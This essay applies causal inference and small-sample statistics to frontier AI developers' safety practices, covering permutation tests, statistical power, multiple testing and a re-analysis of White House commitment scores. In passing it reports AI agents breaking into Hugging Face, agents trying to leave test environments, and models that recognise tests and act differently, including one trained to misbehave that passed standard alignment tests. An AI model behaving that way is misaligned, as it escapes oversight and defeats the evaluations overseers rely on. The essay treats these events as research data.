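# Natural Experiments and Small-Sample Inference About Frontier AI Developers

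## The question and the few developers it can be asked of

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Published lists include only nine to about a dozen. Each developer has safety practices, which are things it does or commits to do to reduce harm from its models. Some have outsiders test a model before release, and some monitor the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) working inside the company. Many publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them.

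Evidence on which of these practices reduce harm is thin, for two reasons. With so few firms, ordinary statistics can detect only very large effects. The firms also choose their own practices, so those that use a given practice differ in many other ways from those that don't.

One question is whether outside testing before release reduces harmful incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its engagement with external testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California has since sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general counts that break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI's testing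 and incident record together give very little support for concluding that outside testing does nothing or even does harm, and some notation shows why.

### Two outcomes for each firm

Statisticians give every firm two potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be the number of harmful incidents a firm would have in a given year with outside testing, and Y(0) the number the same firm would have in the same year without it. The effect of testing on that firm is Y(1) − Y(0), which is negative if testing helps. Nobody can ever compute it directly, because the firm either tests that year or doesn't. If D is 1 for a firm that tests and 0 for one that does not, the observed number is

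Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0).

The other number, the counterfactual, cannot be observed. For a firm that tests, it is what would have happened to the same firm without testing. More disclosure would not reveal it, because even OpenAI has no record of what would have happened in 2026 if it had made the opposite choice.

Four invented firms show what follows. The table contains both potential outcomes, which no real table could.

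| Firm | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect | Tests? | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | −3 | yes | 7 |
| B | 8 | 6 | −2 | yes | 6 |
| C | 4 | 3 | −1 | no | 4 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 | no | 2 |

Testing hurts none of these firms and prevents 1.5 incidents per firm on average. But an outsider sees only the last two columns. The firms that test average 6.5 incidents, the firms that don't average 3, and testing appears to add 3.5. The gap splits exactly into two parts:

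observed difference = average effect on the firms that test + difference in Y(0) between the two groups

or 3.5 = −2.5 + 6. The 6 has nothing to do with testing. A and B would have had more incidents anyway.

A confounder produces such a gap by affecting both whether a firm adopts a practice and how safe its outcomes are. The obvious candidate here is the amount of powerful AI a firm runs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of roughly 30,000 agents at work inside the company at any one time in August 2026, and OpenAI's figure of 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour in its research organisation. Firms that run AI on that scale have more for outsiders to test and more that can go wrong.

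In a randomised experiment the researcher assigns the practice by lottery, so nothing about a firm can influence whether it gets the practice. This removes the bias, because the difference in Y(0) between the two groups averages zero over all the draws the lottery could have made. The difference need not be zero in the draw that happens, and with only four firms this chance error can be large. There are six ways to pick two of the four firms above for testing. The six observed differences average −1.5, the true effect, but they range from −6.5 to +3.5.

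In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control assign a practice in a way close to random. Suppose an outside evaluator loses half its staff, and two models due for testing are released untested. If the staff left for reasons unconnected with those models, the untested releases are a fair indication of what the tested ones would have been like without testing. The researcher has to argue in each case that the cause was unconnected, whereas a lottery would have guaranteed it.

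A plain comparison of firms has neither random assignment nor a natural experiment behind it. Each firm chose its own practices, usually for reasons related to the outcome. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which ITPro reports it did under political pressure after that summer's incidents. Here the incidents led to the practice, so a comparison that assumes only that the practice affects incidents will be wrong.

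The notation also relies on two unstated assumptions that are doubtful for frontier developers. One is that "the practice" is a single thing, but the term "outside testing", for example, covers different arrangements. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from a governance research centre, describes most third-party evaluation so far as tests through external interfaces before deployment. OpenAI's November agreements instead offer assessors some of the company's internal resources, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

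The difference matters for the Hugging Face case. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint, the version of a model saved just before release, could not have caught the break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. If that is right, Y(1) equals Y(0) for that incident under the old form of testing, and the incident provides no evidence about the new form. Apollo is one of OpenAI's four assessors and has an interest in deeper access, but its point about timing depends on dates that others can check.

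Recording only whether a developer has a framework also misses changes in the framework's content. *Published company policies*, an archive kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, holds nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023. The variable would be "yes" for all nine, although the Future of Life Institute objects that version 3.0 weakened the company's commitment to pause.

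The other assumption is that one firm's outcome does not depend on what the other firms do. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and it is common in this industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised embedded evaluators in response to Anthropic's pledge to host them. Pledges to pause have weakened, with some companies now making theirs conditional on what competitors do. When firms respond to each other this closely, an "untreated" firm does not show what would happen if no firm adopted the practice.

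### How many developers there are

The count depends on the definition, and the definition can settle in advance which questions have an answer.

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies that had published a safety framework as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. Only the first five of these twelve were also graded by the Institute, so the two lists together cover sixteen companies.

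A third list comes from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty have done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai) and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published documents of other kinds. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the agreement nor published a framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

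| Definition | Firms | With a framework | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded by the Future of Life Institute | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Framework on METR's list | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| On either of those lists | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Signed the Seoul commitments | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The twelve firms cannot be used to test whether having a framework makes a firm safer, because they all have one. The nine allow a comparison of five with frameworks against four without, but all five belong to American companies, while three of the other four are Chinese and the fourth is French. A difference between the groups could come from the frameworks or from almost anything else that differs between those countries.

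Extending the list to twenty makes the sample larger but less relevant. Samsung's document, for example, covers AI that runs on its devices, and few people would call Samsung a frontier developer on that basis.

New York will soon have an official count of the large frontier developers operating in the state, because its RAISE Act requires them to register by January 1, 2027. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The count may not match any of the rows above, because the law's definition doesn't depend on a firm's framework or reputation.

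### What to count when no catastrophe has happened

Safety frameworks mostly aim to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or permanently escaping human control. No such event has occurred, so the count for every firm is zero, and researchers have to measure something else.

Incidents are the nearest substitute. They are real events with real victims, and the first run of them came in 2026. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research describe a series of containable losses of control that all began in internal deployment and involved all the leading companies. Recording only whether a firm had an incident would therefore hardly separate the leading firms. Incident counts vary more, but they miss undetected or unreported incidents.

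That omission can reverse a result. Suppose a firm has ten incidents a year and three become public. After outside testers arrive, the true number falls to six, but the testers are good at finding incidents, so five become public. The public count has risen from three to five even though incidents fell by 40 percent. These numbers are invented, but the problem is a real concern for any practice that consists of looking harder for incidents.

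Near misses are events that would have done harm if something had not stopped them, such as when a monitor blocks an agent's attempt to leave its test environment. They should be far more common than incidents, so they appeal to anyone short of data. But the records leave out whatever no monitor or person noticed, and the companies keep them internally. At Anthropic, according to figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them.

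Comparing such figures across firms is even less reliable. Anthropic flags one or two in every thousand transcripts. OpenAI's reporting implies that it escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding runs for review. The first rate is ten to two hundred times the second, but that doesn't show whose agents behave better, because a flag and an escalation are different events. Each company also reports voluntarily and uses its own measures.

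Rates of misbehaviour in tests avoid some of this. A researcher can put the same scenario to every firm's model a thousand times, without waiting for someone to be harmed. But the rates don't measure behaviour outside the test, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and act accordingly. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Anthropic also warns, in a November 2026 paper covered by Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a real conversation develops.

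Disclosures, such as published test results, incident reports and the documents that accompany a new model, are the easiest data to collect. But a firm can follow safety practices it hasn't published, or fail to follow ones it has. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found no safety framework documentation for ten of them. Only one of the five agents from Chinese-incorporated companies had a framework, though these companies may comply without public documents. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. Disclosure is also a poor outcome for judging any rule that requires it, since the rule can increase disclosure without affecting harm.

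### Four claims

"Outside testing works" can mean at least four things, and they need very different evidence.

1. The firm carried out the practice.
2. The practice changed the outcome in one case.
3. The practice changes outcomes on average.
4. The practice would do the same at other firms, or with later models.

Establishing whether a firm carried out a practice can be difficult. In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the arrangement that followed in November involved four organisations with narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal messaging system. According to one critic, only two assessors had apparent permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that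 it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under a White House accord but plainly falls short of Altman's pledge. Whether OpenAI carried out the practice therefore depends on which promise a researcher uses to define it, and settling the question requires documents and access rather than statistics.

Saying that testing changed the outcome in one case means that Y(1) and Y(0) differed for one firm on one occasion. If an evaluator finds a flaw and the company delays the release to repair the model, testing changed the outcome only if the company would not have found the flaw anyway. One firm is enough to study this, provided the evidence from inside the case is good. Apollo also makes a claim about a single case, Hugging Face, but argues that final-checkpoint testing would have made no difference there.

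An average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a stated group of firms. The four claims assert progressively more, but establishing a stronger one does not always require establishing the weaker ones, because a large randomised trial can establish an average effect without identifying a single firm that the practice saved. Frontier developers, by contrast, offer a handful of well-documented cases and very little to average over. Nine or twelve firms are also close to the whole population rather than a sample from a larger one, so an average over them describes only those firms in those years until someone argues for extending it.

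Regulators usually need that extension, and it is the most open to error of the four. A rule written in 2027 will apply to companies that did not volunteer for the practice and to models that do not exist yet. Conditions inside the firms also change fast enough to make even good evidence out of date. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, so a study of human review at Anthropic that ended in February would have described a company in which people still led nearly all of that work.

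## What a statistical test can detect with eight or twelve firms

A comparison of firms would be most reliable if a lottery decided which developers had outsiders test their models, because only chance error would remain. Even then, with eight or twelve firms, most plausible effects would be too small to detect.

### The permutation test

A permutation test compares the observed difference with those obtained by reassigning the treated label in every possible way. It starts from a sharp null hypothesis, which says that the practice had no effect on the number of incidents at any firm, so Y(1) = Y(0) for each of them. Under that hypothesis, each firm's observed count is also its missing potential outcome, so we can calculate the difference that every other assignment would have produced.

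Take eight invented firms. The four with outside testing had 1, 2, 3 and 6 incidents, and the four without it had 4, 7, 8 and 9. The averages are 3 and 7. The number of ways to pick four firms out of eight is

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70.

The adopters had 12 incidents in total. Only one other group of four has a total that low, the firms with 1, 2, 3 and 4 incidents. So 2 of the 70 draws favour the practice at least as strongly as the real one, and the p-value, which is the share of such draws, is 2/70 = 0.029. This is a one-sided test, because it counts only draws that favour the practice. A researcher who would also have reported a harmful effect has to add the two equally extreme draws in the other direction, which gives 4/70 = 0.057. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if p is 0.05 or less, so the one-sided result is significant and the two-sided result is not. The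 two-sided result falls short even though the adopters had less than half as many incidents as the others and included the three safest firms.

The p-value is smallest when every adopter did better than every non-adopter. It is then one divided by the number of possible draws.

| Adopters | Firms | Possible draws | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 70 | 1/70 = 0.014 |
| 3 | 8 | 56 | 1/56 = 0.018 |
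| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 5 | 9 | 126 | 1/126 = 0.008 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 1/12 = 0.083 |
| 6 | 12 | 924 | 1/924 = 0.001 |

With only one adopter, a test that assigns the adopter label at random cannot give a p-value of 0.05 or lower unless there are at least twenty firms. Even if the adopter had no incidents and every other firm had a hundred, the label would land on the adopter by chance one time in eight with eight firms, or one time in twelve with twelve. *Inference with few treated units*, a survey of methods by Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), gives the same minimum p-value, 1/(number of controls + 1). Of the lists of developers above, only the list of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments is long enough.

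Collecting more data from each firm doesn't lower the smallest p-value a permutation test can produce. Hagemann (2017), in *Placebo Inference on Treatment Effects When the Number of Clusters Is Small*, adapts the test to a few large clusters, which here would be firms with many observations each, and finds that it performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated clusters. But there are only 20 ways to pick three firms out of six, so the smallest one-sided p-value would still be 1/20 even if a million transcripts per firm made each firm's average very precise.

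The sharp null is also a stronger claim than "no effect on average". Outside testing might reduce incidents at some firms and increase them at others that become less careful because someone else is checking. The average effect could then be zero while outcomes became more variable. Alvarez and colleagues point out that a permutation test can reject more often than its nominal rate in that case.

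Without a real lottery, a small p-value only makes coincidence an unlikely explanation. In the previous section's four-firm table, the p-value for "testing does harm" is 1/6. With twenty firms and the same confounding, the statistical test would have produced strong evidence for that false conclusion.

### How large an effect has to be

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. It depends on the number of firms and on the effect's size relative to the ordinary variation between firms, so statisticians usually measure effects in standard deviations.

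The most common test for two averages is the t-test, which divides the difference by an estimate of its standard error. With four firms in each group and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is

σ × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.71σ.

With only four firms in each group, the estimate of σ is unreliable, so the t-test requires the difference to exceed 2.45 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. The observed difference therefore has to be at least 1.7 estimated standard deviations. The true difference has to be about 2.4 standard deviations for the test to detect it 80 percent of the time, the conventional target. With six firms in each group, it has to be about 1.8.

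Very few policies have effects as large as 2.4 standard deviations. If firms without a practice average ten incidents a year with a standard deviation of four, an effect of that size means the practice prevents about 9.5 of the ten. A randomly chosen adopter would have fewer incidents than a randomly chosen non-adopter about 95 times in 100.

The table gives power for smaller effects, assuming normally distributed outcomes with the same spread in both groups. The third column shows the average size of statistically significant estimates as a multiple of the true effect.

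| True difference, in standard deviations | Power, four firms against four | Exaggeration of significant estimates | Firms needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 3.2 times | 128 |
| 1.0 | 22% | 1.8 times | 34 |
| 2.4 | 80% | 1.1 times | 8 |

A practice that improved outcomes by a full standard deviation would be well worth requiring, but a comparison of eight firms would fail to detect the effect nearly four times in five. Finding no significant difference between firms with and without a practice is therefore almost no evidence against it. Even if the two groups had the same average, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 1.7 standard deviations in each direction, so the data would be consistent with a large benefit or a large harm.

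The exaggeration in the third column comes from the significance threshold. When the true difference is half a standard deviation and only estimates of roughly 1.7 standard deviations or more are significant, every significant estimate must be much too large. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average overestimate the exaggeration ratio, and call the chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign the Type S error rate. For normally distributed estimates, they find a ratio of only 1.12 at 80 percent power. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50 percent, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10 percent. In the first row of the table above, where power is 9 percent, about one significant result in twenty has the wrong sign.

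Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people that seemed to show attractive parents have more daughters. Of the first children of the most attractive parents, 56 percent were girls, against 48 percent for everyone else, with a p-value of 0.015. The standard error was 3.3 percentage points, so only an observed difference of more than 6.5 points would have been significant. But other research on sex ratios has mostly found differences of around one point or less. If the true difference was one point, a significant estimate from this design would on average be eight times the true size, and it would have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time. If the true difference was 0.3 points, the estimate would on average be 25 times the true size.

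In this example, Gelman and Carlin took the plausible effect from outside the study. They warn against using the study's own estimate, which selection and chance have probably inflated. But there is hardly any outside literature on safety practices at frontier developers, so the best a researcher can do is repeat the calculation for several assumed effects, as in the table.

Statisticians disagree about how useful these error rates are. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a recent critique, argues that they help neither in designing a study nor in interpreting its results, and that it is better to test against the smallest effect that would matter than against exactly zero. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, quotes Gelman as saying that he sees the calculations as having rhetorical value, and objects that the 2014 paper recommended them much more forcefully. Gelman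 (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, had already written that he wouldn't typically use them, because he doesn't want to summarise results by their significance. This debate doesn't help a researcher with only eight firms, because the critics' alternative requires a difference to clear a minimum effect as well as zero, which takes more data. Significant estimates would also still be inflated, whether or not the inflation is called a Type M error.

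### Rare incidents

Averages are a clumsy way to analyse serious incidents, which may number only a handful in a year. There is a simpler test when the two groups of firms have equal exposure, meaning for example that they run the same number of agents for the same length of time. If the practice does nothing, each incident is as likely to happen in one group as in the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance that all n incidents fall on the same side, whichever side that is, is

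2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

If five serious incidents happened in a year, all at firms without outside testing, the p-value would be 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5 percent level. A sixth incident at such a firm would lower it to 0.031, which is significant.

The chance that all six incidents happen at non-adopters depends on how many agents each group runs. If adopters run only a third of all agents and the practice has no effect, each incident has a two-thirds chance of happening at a non-adopter, and the chance that all six do is (2/3)⁶ = 0.088. If the two groups run equal numbers of agents, it is (1/2)⁶ = 0.016. A researcher who doesn't know how much AI each firm runs can't tell which figure is right.

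Patterns as clean as six to zero need a practice that prevents nearly everything. If a practice halves the rate of incidents, adopters will have one incident for every two at the other firms, or a third of the total. The test then has to distinguish a coin that lands on the adopters' side one time in three from one that does so half the time. For a two-sided 5 percent test with 80 percent power, the usual approximation is

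n = [(1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.47) / (1/2 − 1/3)]² ≈ 68,

where 0.50 and 0.47 are the standard deviations of a single toss of each coin. So it takes about 70 incidents, split roughly 47 to 23, to detect a halving. A practice that prevented nine in ten would need only about ten incidents. At five serious incidents a year across the industry, the first study would take fourteen years.

The 70 incidents also have to be independent, but incidents at the same firm often share a cause, such as one badly configured test environment. Several incidents from one cause provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so the 80 incidents that California's attorney general counts may not be enough.

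The count of catastrophes is zero, but that rules out only high rates. If catastrophes happen independently at a constant rate and three were expected over some period, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or 5 percent. A record without catastrophes therefore rules out, at the 95 percent level, only rates at which three or more would be expected. Twelve firms over five years make 60 firm-years, so five years without a catastrophe at any of them would be compatible with a rate of one every 20 firm-years, or one every 20 months across the industry. Such a record could not show whether firms with a given practice were safer than the rest.

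### Why ordinary standard errors fail with few adopters

When only a few firms have adopted the practice, the standard error from a regression is usually far too small. The software still prints it, along with a p-value, because it does so for any number of firms.

Alvarez and colleagues show why with the simplest case, a difference between two averages. If N₁ firms are treated and N₀ are not, the variance of the estimated effect is

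σ₁²/N₁ + σ₀²/N₀,

where σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of outcomes in the two groups. The standard "robust" method allows the two variances to differ, and so estimates σ₁² from the treated firms alone. With one treated firm, the regression fits that firm perfectly. Its outcome equals the treated average, the residual is zero, and the estimate of σ₁² is zero too. The first and much larger term disappears from the formula, as though the treated firm's result contained no luck at all.

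They then simulated the consequences, always with 100 controls. Every unit's outcome was a random draw from the same normal distribution, so the treatment had no effect. A 5 percent test should have rejected the true null hypothesis 5 percent of the time.

| Treated units | True variance divided by average estimated variance | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 84% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 35% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 22% |
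| 4 | 1.4 | 16% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 15% |

These conditions were favourable because outcomes were normally distributed and variances were equal. According to the survey, results with five treated units might be worse than 15 percent in other settings. Real data on developers will not fit these assumptions as well.

Adding more untreated firms as controls does not help. Under the same assumptions, a test with one adopter among eight firms gives false rejections about 54 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent with 100 controls. Extra controls only shrink the untreated firms' contribution to the variance, which was already small. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for applied economists, make the same point about clustered data, where the standard error for a single treated cluster can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. They add that having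 very few untreated clusters is just as bad when treatment covers whole clusters, which will be the usual situation when a practice has become an industry norm with one or two holdouts.

The remedies that Alvarez and colleagues review all get the missing information from somewhere else, and each needs an assumption to do so.

One group of methods uses the spread in outcomes among untreated firms to estimate how much the adopter's outcome could vary by chance. These methods assume that chance variation is the same for the adopter as for the other firms. The basic version also assumes that the effect of the practice doesn't itself vary by chance. For frontier developers, the first assumption means that OpenAI's incident count would fluctuate from year to year about as much as Magic's or Naver's, which is hard to believe of firms so different in size. A later variant rescales the spread for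 observed differences such as size, but it needs many untreated firms to estimate the scale.

Another group of tests compares the firm that adopted a practice with its own past. These tests require no assumptions about other firms, but they need data from many periods before the practice began, and the chance variation has to be similar throughout. Anthropic handed so much of its research to Claude during 2026 that its incident record from early in the year is a poor guide to normal variation at the end of the year.

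With several adopters, a researcher can estimate the effect at each one and calculate how often the average would be at least as large if each estimate were equally likely to be positive or negative. These sign-change tests work even if the adopters' results are noisier than other firms', provided their errors are symmetric around zero and the expected effect is the same at each adopter. As with the coin tosses above, if all five of five adopters improve, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so a test at the 5 percent level needs at least six adopters.

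Hagemann (2020), in *Inference with a Single Treated Cluster*, presents a test that can do more with one adopter than a permutation test can. It can be run at the 10 percent level with 10 controls and at the 5 percent level with 15. Each firm's estimate has to be approximately normal, which requires many observations per firm, and the researcher has to set a limit on how much more variable the adopter is than the controls. Hagemann suggests that researchers could instead report the limit at which the finding is no longer significant. A result that holds when the adopter's standard deviation is ten times that of the controls is more credible than one that holds only up to a factor of two. With one adopter among twelve developers, there are eleven controls, enough for the 10 percent test if the industry can agree on a measure that each firm records many times.

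The survey recommends choosing a method first by whether its assumptions are believable in the case at hand, and only then by its power. If several methods have believable assumptions, a researcher can report all their p-values. Relying on the largest is safe as long as at least one of the methods is valid, but with very few adopters it may come from a test that had almost no chance of rejecting the null hypothesis.

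### More practices than firms

So far this section has considered a single practice, chosen in advance. But developers have dozens of practices, and someone who searches them for one that distinguishes safe firms from unsafe ones will often find one that does so only by chance.

Suppose there are 65 practices, the number of criteria on which Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks, and none of them has any effect. Each firm adopts each practice by the flip of a coin. Eight firms fall into a safer group and a less safe group according to their incidents. For any one practice, the chance that the adopters are exactly the safer group is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. The chance that they are exactly the other group is the same, so a practice separates the two groups perfectly with probability 1/128. The chance that at least one of the 65 does so is

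1 − (127/128)⁶⁵ = 0.40.

With twelve firms, the chance of finding a perfect pattern falls to 1 − (2047/2048)⁶⁵, or about 3 percent. If only patterns in which the safer firms are the adopters count, the chance is about 22 percent with eight firms and 1.6 percent with twelve. Patterns with one firm out of place are far more common, and a researcher can usually find a reason why that firm is an exception.

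The standard correction for multiple tests divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 65 practices, the threshold is 0.05/65 = 0.00077. The smallest possible p-value is 1/70 for eight firms split evenly and 1/924, or 0.0011, for twelve, so no pattern among twelve developers would survive the correction. A test would need at least thirteen firms, split six and seven, to reach the threshold.

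Unlike coin flips, real practices tend to occur together. A firm with a detailed framework tends to have many of them, which makes the 65 tests less like 65 separate chances to go wrong but also makes the practices' effects harder to separate. If the same four firms have both outside testing and a whistleblower policy, we can't tell by comparing firms which of the two matters. A regression can't separate them either, because infinitely many combinations of 65 effects will fit eight outcomes exactly.

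Naming the practice and the outcome before looking at the data removes the problem of searching, but firms may still adopt practices in bundles. With eight firms split evenly, a researcher can test at most three practices, because the smallest possible p-value, 1/70, is below 0.05/3 but above 0.05/4. In reality, the outcomes are public before anyone designs the study. A researcher who already knows which companies had a bad summer in 2026 can't choose a practice as if they didn't know, so the cleanest test would use incidents from the following year.

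### When the firms are the whole population

Some readers will object that none of this applies, because statistical tests exist to generalise from a sample to a population, and a table of all twelve frontier developers contains the whole population. On this view, if the table shows that adopters had fewer incidents than the others last year, no test is needed to establish it.

Sociologists often work with datasets that nobody could add to, even in principle, because they already contain all the data there are. Berk, Western and Weiss call these apparent populations. Describing one doesn't require a significance test. For example, we can find out whether the five companies with frameworks on the Future of Life Institute's list got higher grades than the four without by comparing the two groups' grades, with no need for a p-value.

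A causal claim, by contrast, remains uncertain even with complete data on every firm, because those data leave out the counterfactuals. The four invented firms in the previous section were also an entire population, yet the observed difference depended heavily on which two of them tested.

Luck in the outcomes is another source of uncertainty. Alvarez and colleagues quote the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who argued in 1944 that one can treat the "whole population as a sample" if the population consists of all the decisions that people might have taken. They give the example of German reunification. It happened once, and it's hard to imagine other countries reunifying, but the economies of Germany and its neighbours could have developed differently afterwards for unrelated reasons. Similarly, a developer's incident count for 2026 depends partly on whether an engineer happened to be looking at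 the right log on a particular evening. A firm that had three incidents might have had five under the same practices, so a difference of that size between firms may not be due to a practice.

The objection does expose a weakness. In a randomized trial, the p-value has a physical meaning because someone drew lots and could have drawn others. No such draw took place among frontier developers, and Haavelmo's population of possible decisions exists only in a model that twelve observations can't check. The p-value from a permutation test is therefore best read as a benchmark for coincidence, giving the share of arbitrary labellings of these same firms that would produce a result at least as strong as the real one.

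Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, note that researchers typically want to extend findings from the data they have to some larger context, but a statistical test alone doesn't justify doing so. Even a p-value of 1/924 from a genuine lottery among today's twelve developers would show nothing about other firms or later models without a further argument that they resemble the ones in the draw.

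## Scorecards, and why firms that sign commitments differ from those that do not

A small comparison can produce a very low p-value if the firms differ enough. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. The first companies to sign scored far above those that signed two months later, and a random division of the same firms would produce a gap that large only about twice in a thousand tries. This doesn't show that signing changed what any company did, because the early signatories probably already differed from the later ones.

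### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from AI companies. They cover red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), sharing information about risks, securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, watermarking, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024.

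The wording was too vague to check directly, so Wang and colleagues broke it into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt. One commitment, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports. A company got one point if its documents showed that it met the indicator, and zero if the researchers didn't find enough evidence.

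The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent, which the paper calls substantial agreement. But two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree 50 percent of the time, so the figure is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team settled the other 117 scores by discussion. Many of the disagreements arose because the commitments were vague. For example, nobody had defined what counts as advancing privacy.

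OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13.3 percent. Some of the points mean little. Eight of the companies received all four watermarking points because they made no audio or image models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

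Security of model weights was the weakest area. Wang and colleagues report that eleven of the 16 companies scored 0 percent on it. They include Palantir among the eleven, but in their table of individual scores Palantir meets all three indicators, which would leave ten companies at 0 percent. They also give two averages for this commitment, 17 percent without Palantir's three points and 22.9 percent with them.

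A company that scores zero here may still protect its weights. Companies have good reason to keep details of their security private, and some signatories hardly develop models at all.

### The gap between early and late signatories

The scores listed in the paper's text convert to these numbers of indicators.

| Signed | Indicators met, out of 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 25, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, Amazon 20, Meta 20, Inflection 11 | 69.0% |
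| September 2023 | IBM 16, Nvidia 15, Salesforce 15, Cohere 13, Adobe 11, Palantir 11, Scale AI 11, Stability AI 11 | 42.9% |
| July 2024 | Apple 4 | 13.3% |

Without Apple, there are 15! / (7! × 8!) = 6,435 ways to pick seven "July" firms from the 15. The real July group met 145 indicators in total, and only 13 of the possible groups, including the real one, met at least that many. Nine of them consist of the six top firms and one other firm. The other four start with the six top firms, replace either Amazon or Meta with IBM, and add Nvidia or Salesforce. The one-sided p-value from the permutation test is therefore 13/6,435, or 0.002. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large gaps in favour of the September firms, would still give a p-value below 0.004.

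The averages don't all match the paper, which gives the September group 44.6 percent instead of 42.9. The difference arises because the table of individual scores gives Palantir 14 points and Scale AI 12, while the text gives both 11. The table's scores raise the September average to 44.6 percent and the average for all 16 companies from 52.5 to 53.3 percent. The preprint's abstract has 53 percent, while the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings has 52. Whichever scores are correct, the error doesn't affect the test, because the count is 13 with both.

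Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, divides the firms even more cleanly. Its six members at the time (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) took the top six places. Only one of the 8,008 ways to pick six firms from 16 gives the top six, so p is about 0.0001. The result would remain significant even after the correction for 65 tests in the previous section.

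### Why the small p-value doesn't settle the cause

All 16 companies signed, so the study has no untreated firms and can't measure the effect of signing. At most it could measure the effect of signing in July instead of September. By the decomposition in the first section, the gap of 26 percentage points is the sum of two parts:

26 = effect of signing early + lead the July firms would have had anyway.

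The permutation test can't determine how much of the 26-point gap came from signing early and how much from a lead the July firms already had. Signing early may have added all 26 points, added nothing, or even lowered the July firms' scores by five points if they were already 31 points ahead.

Adding more firms wouldn't help, because the lead that existed before signing would be just as large. The comparison lacks a reason to think that the two groups started out alike.

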